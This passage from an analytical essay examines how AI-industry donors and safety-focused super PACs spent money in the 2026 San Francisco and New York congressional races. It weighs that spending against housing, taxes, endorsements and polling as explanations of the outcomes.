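The industry explanation accounts for the sides in these races only if it treats the industry as divided. One leading AI developer helped pay for the campaigns of two candidates who had written AI safety laws, while the president of another helped pay for the effort to defeat one of them.

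Schlossberg described the New York race as "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", while Carson called it a fight between "two philosophical movements". Much of the $27 million came from outside the two companies, although Rogelberg, in a description similar to Schlossberg's, attributed all of it to them. Brockman and the investors were funding Leading the Future, while OpenAI itself had supported the final RAISE Act. On the other side, Larsen made his own pledge, and Carson's group had raised more from nongovernmental organizations than from Anthropic.

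Carson's description fits the evidence better, although his donors had interests of their own. Larsen owned part of Anthropic, which already published the kind of safety framework that the new laws required.

Party may have mattered more among the donors than among the candidates. Brown and colleagues wrote that some technology leaders had embraced both Trump and light regulation, while much of the industry remained Democratic and wanted some safeguards. That would explain why large Trump donors paid for ads in a Democratic primary. But the pattern is not consistent, since Elon Musk, the article's example of someone who had moved toward Trump and deregulation, had supported SB 1047.

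Leading the Future does not seem to have opposed Wiener as it opposed Bores, at least at first. In late June Kovacevich said New York's primary was the only race so far that both sides of the AI industry had fought over. By then AI money was already supporting Wiener, according to Chakrabarti's complaint. Wiener was the more obvious target because he had written both SB 1047 and SB 53. The super PAC may have thought he was too likely to win and Bores was easier to beat, but this is a guess.

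In San Francisco, two candidates favored regulating AI. Wiener was a safety advocate backed by a group that an AI company helped fund, and Chan called for strict rules and criticized the industry's influence. Voters who wanted AI regulated had to decide whether they cared more about Wiener's experience or about who was paying to elect him.

SEIU California and other unions supported Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024, but Chan had support from labor groups in 2026, according to KQED (2026). Safety advocates and labor had been allies on the bill, but a member of Congress would also vote on wages and taxes, so they could favor different candidates.

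### Housing, taxes and the limits of two elections

San Francisco's voters had many reasons besides AI to choose between Wiener and Chan. Mission Local (2026) reported that all three leading candidates knew the cost of living was the top concern for most residents. Wiener wanted more housing of every kind, and his supporters included groups that campaign for construction. Chan wanted to focus on affordable housing and objected to luxury condos and other market-rate developments. Some voters might have chosen or rejected Wiener because of housing, whatever they thought of his position on AI.

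They also disagreed about taxes. Wiener had written a measure to fund Bay Area public transit with a regional sales tax, which angered some unions because shoppers would pay the tax instead of businesses. At a debate on March 31, Chan told him that she would have to hold her nose and vote for it. Wiener answered that a business tax would have made "the whole thing" fall apart, while a sales tax could pass, according to Mission Local (2026). Chakrabarti also asked Wiener at the debate why he did not support a surcharge on large corporations with very highly paid executives, and suggested that he was afraid of his donors (KQED, *SF House Candidates Clash on Taxes, Transit in Debate to Replace Pelosi*, 2026).

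The October 1 debate covered Israel as well as AI (Gilman 2026, *AI was the hot new topic at San Francisco's first congressional debate*). When Wiener celebrated finishing first in the primary, he listed "smart guardrails on AI" third among five issues, after housing and holding immigration agents accountable.

Wiener's lead in the primary is a reason to doubt that AI decided the general election, because it came before the alarm in September and the debates in October, when AI became a leading subject of the campaign. In an early count on primary night, Wiener had 37,562 votes, Chan 24,276 and Chakrabarti 11,689. If all of Chakrabarti's voters had chosen Chan, she would have had 35,965 votes and still been behind. The count was partial, and more people vote in November, but his lead was clear.

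Lasher, too, had advantages unrelated to AI. He campaigned on housing, affordability and his long experience in Democratic politics, and he had Nadler's support. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, provided $10 million in support. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, that made about $18 million in outside money that helped Lasher or hurt Bores, roughly as much as the groups supporting Bores spent. Bores therefore lost without having an enormous financial advantage.

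National polling also suggests that AI was a minor issue for most people, at least before the summer. In a survey of more than 6,000 people, Blue Rose Research found that AI had grown in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. A March poll by NBC News found that 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but people who dislike a technology don't necessarily choose a member of Congress because of it. San Francisco may be an exception, because the industry is based there and the general election followed the summer's hacks.

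Neither money nor endorsements consistently predicted the winner. The candidate with Public First Action's support won in San Francisco and lost in New York, while Nadler's choice won and Pelosi's lost. Both winners were favorites. Courthouse News had described Wiener that way, and Rogelberg wrote that Lasher was expected to beat Bores. The money may have changed the margins, or each side's spending may have offset the other's. Finding out would require surveying voters in each district about their reasons, preferably before and after they saw the ads.

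The two electorates also differed. Only registered Democrats could vote in New York's primary, while Republicans and independents could also vote in San Francisco's general election. Even if AI policy had decided both races, the results would reflect the opinions of different groups. They also would not show how voters feel about a candidate who opposes regulating AI, because none of the four finalists opposed it.

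Kovacevich thought the money was partly meant to show politicians that Leading the Future would punish anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input, and that Public First Action would protect those who did. By late June, the two sides had spent more than $50 million on 2026 elections, including nearly $28 million from groups favoring safety rules, according to figures from Transformer that Rogelberg cited. If those figures cover the same groups as the New York totals, about two-thirds of the safety side's money had gone to defend Bores. A legislator who sponsored a similar bill but ran in a less famous race could not count on that much help.
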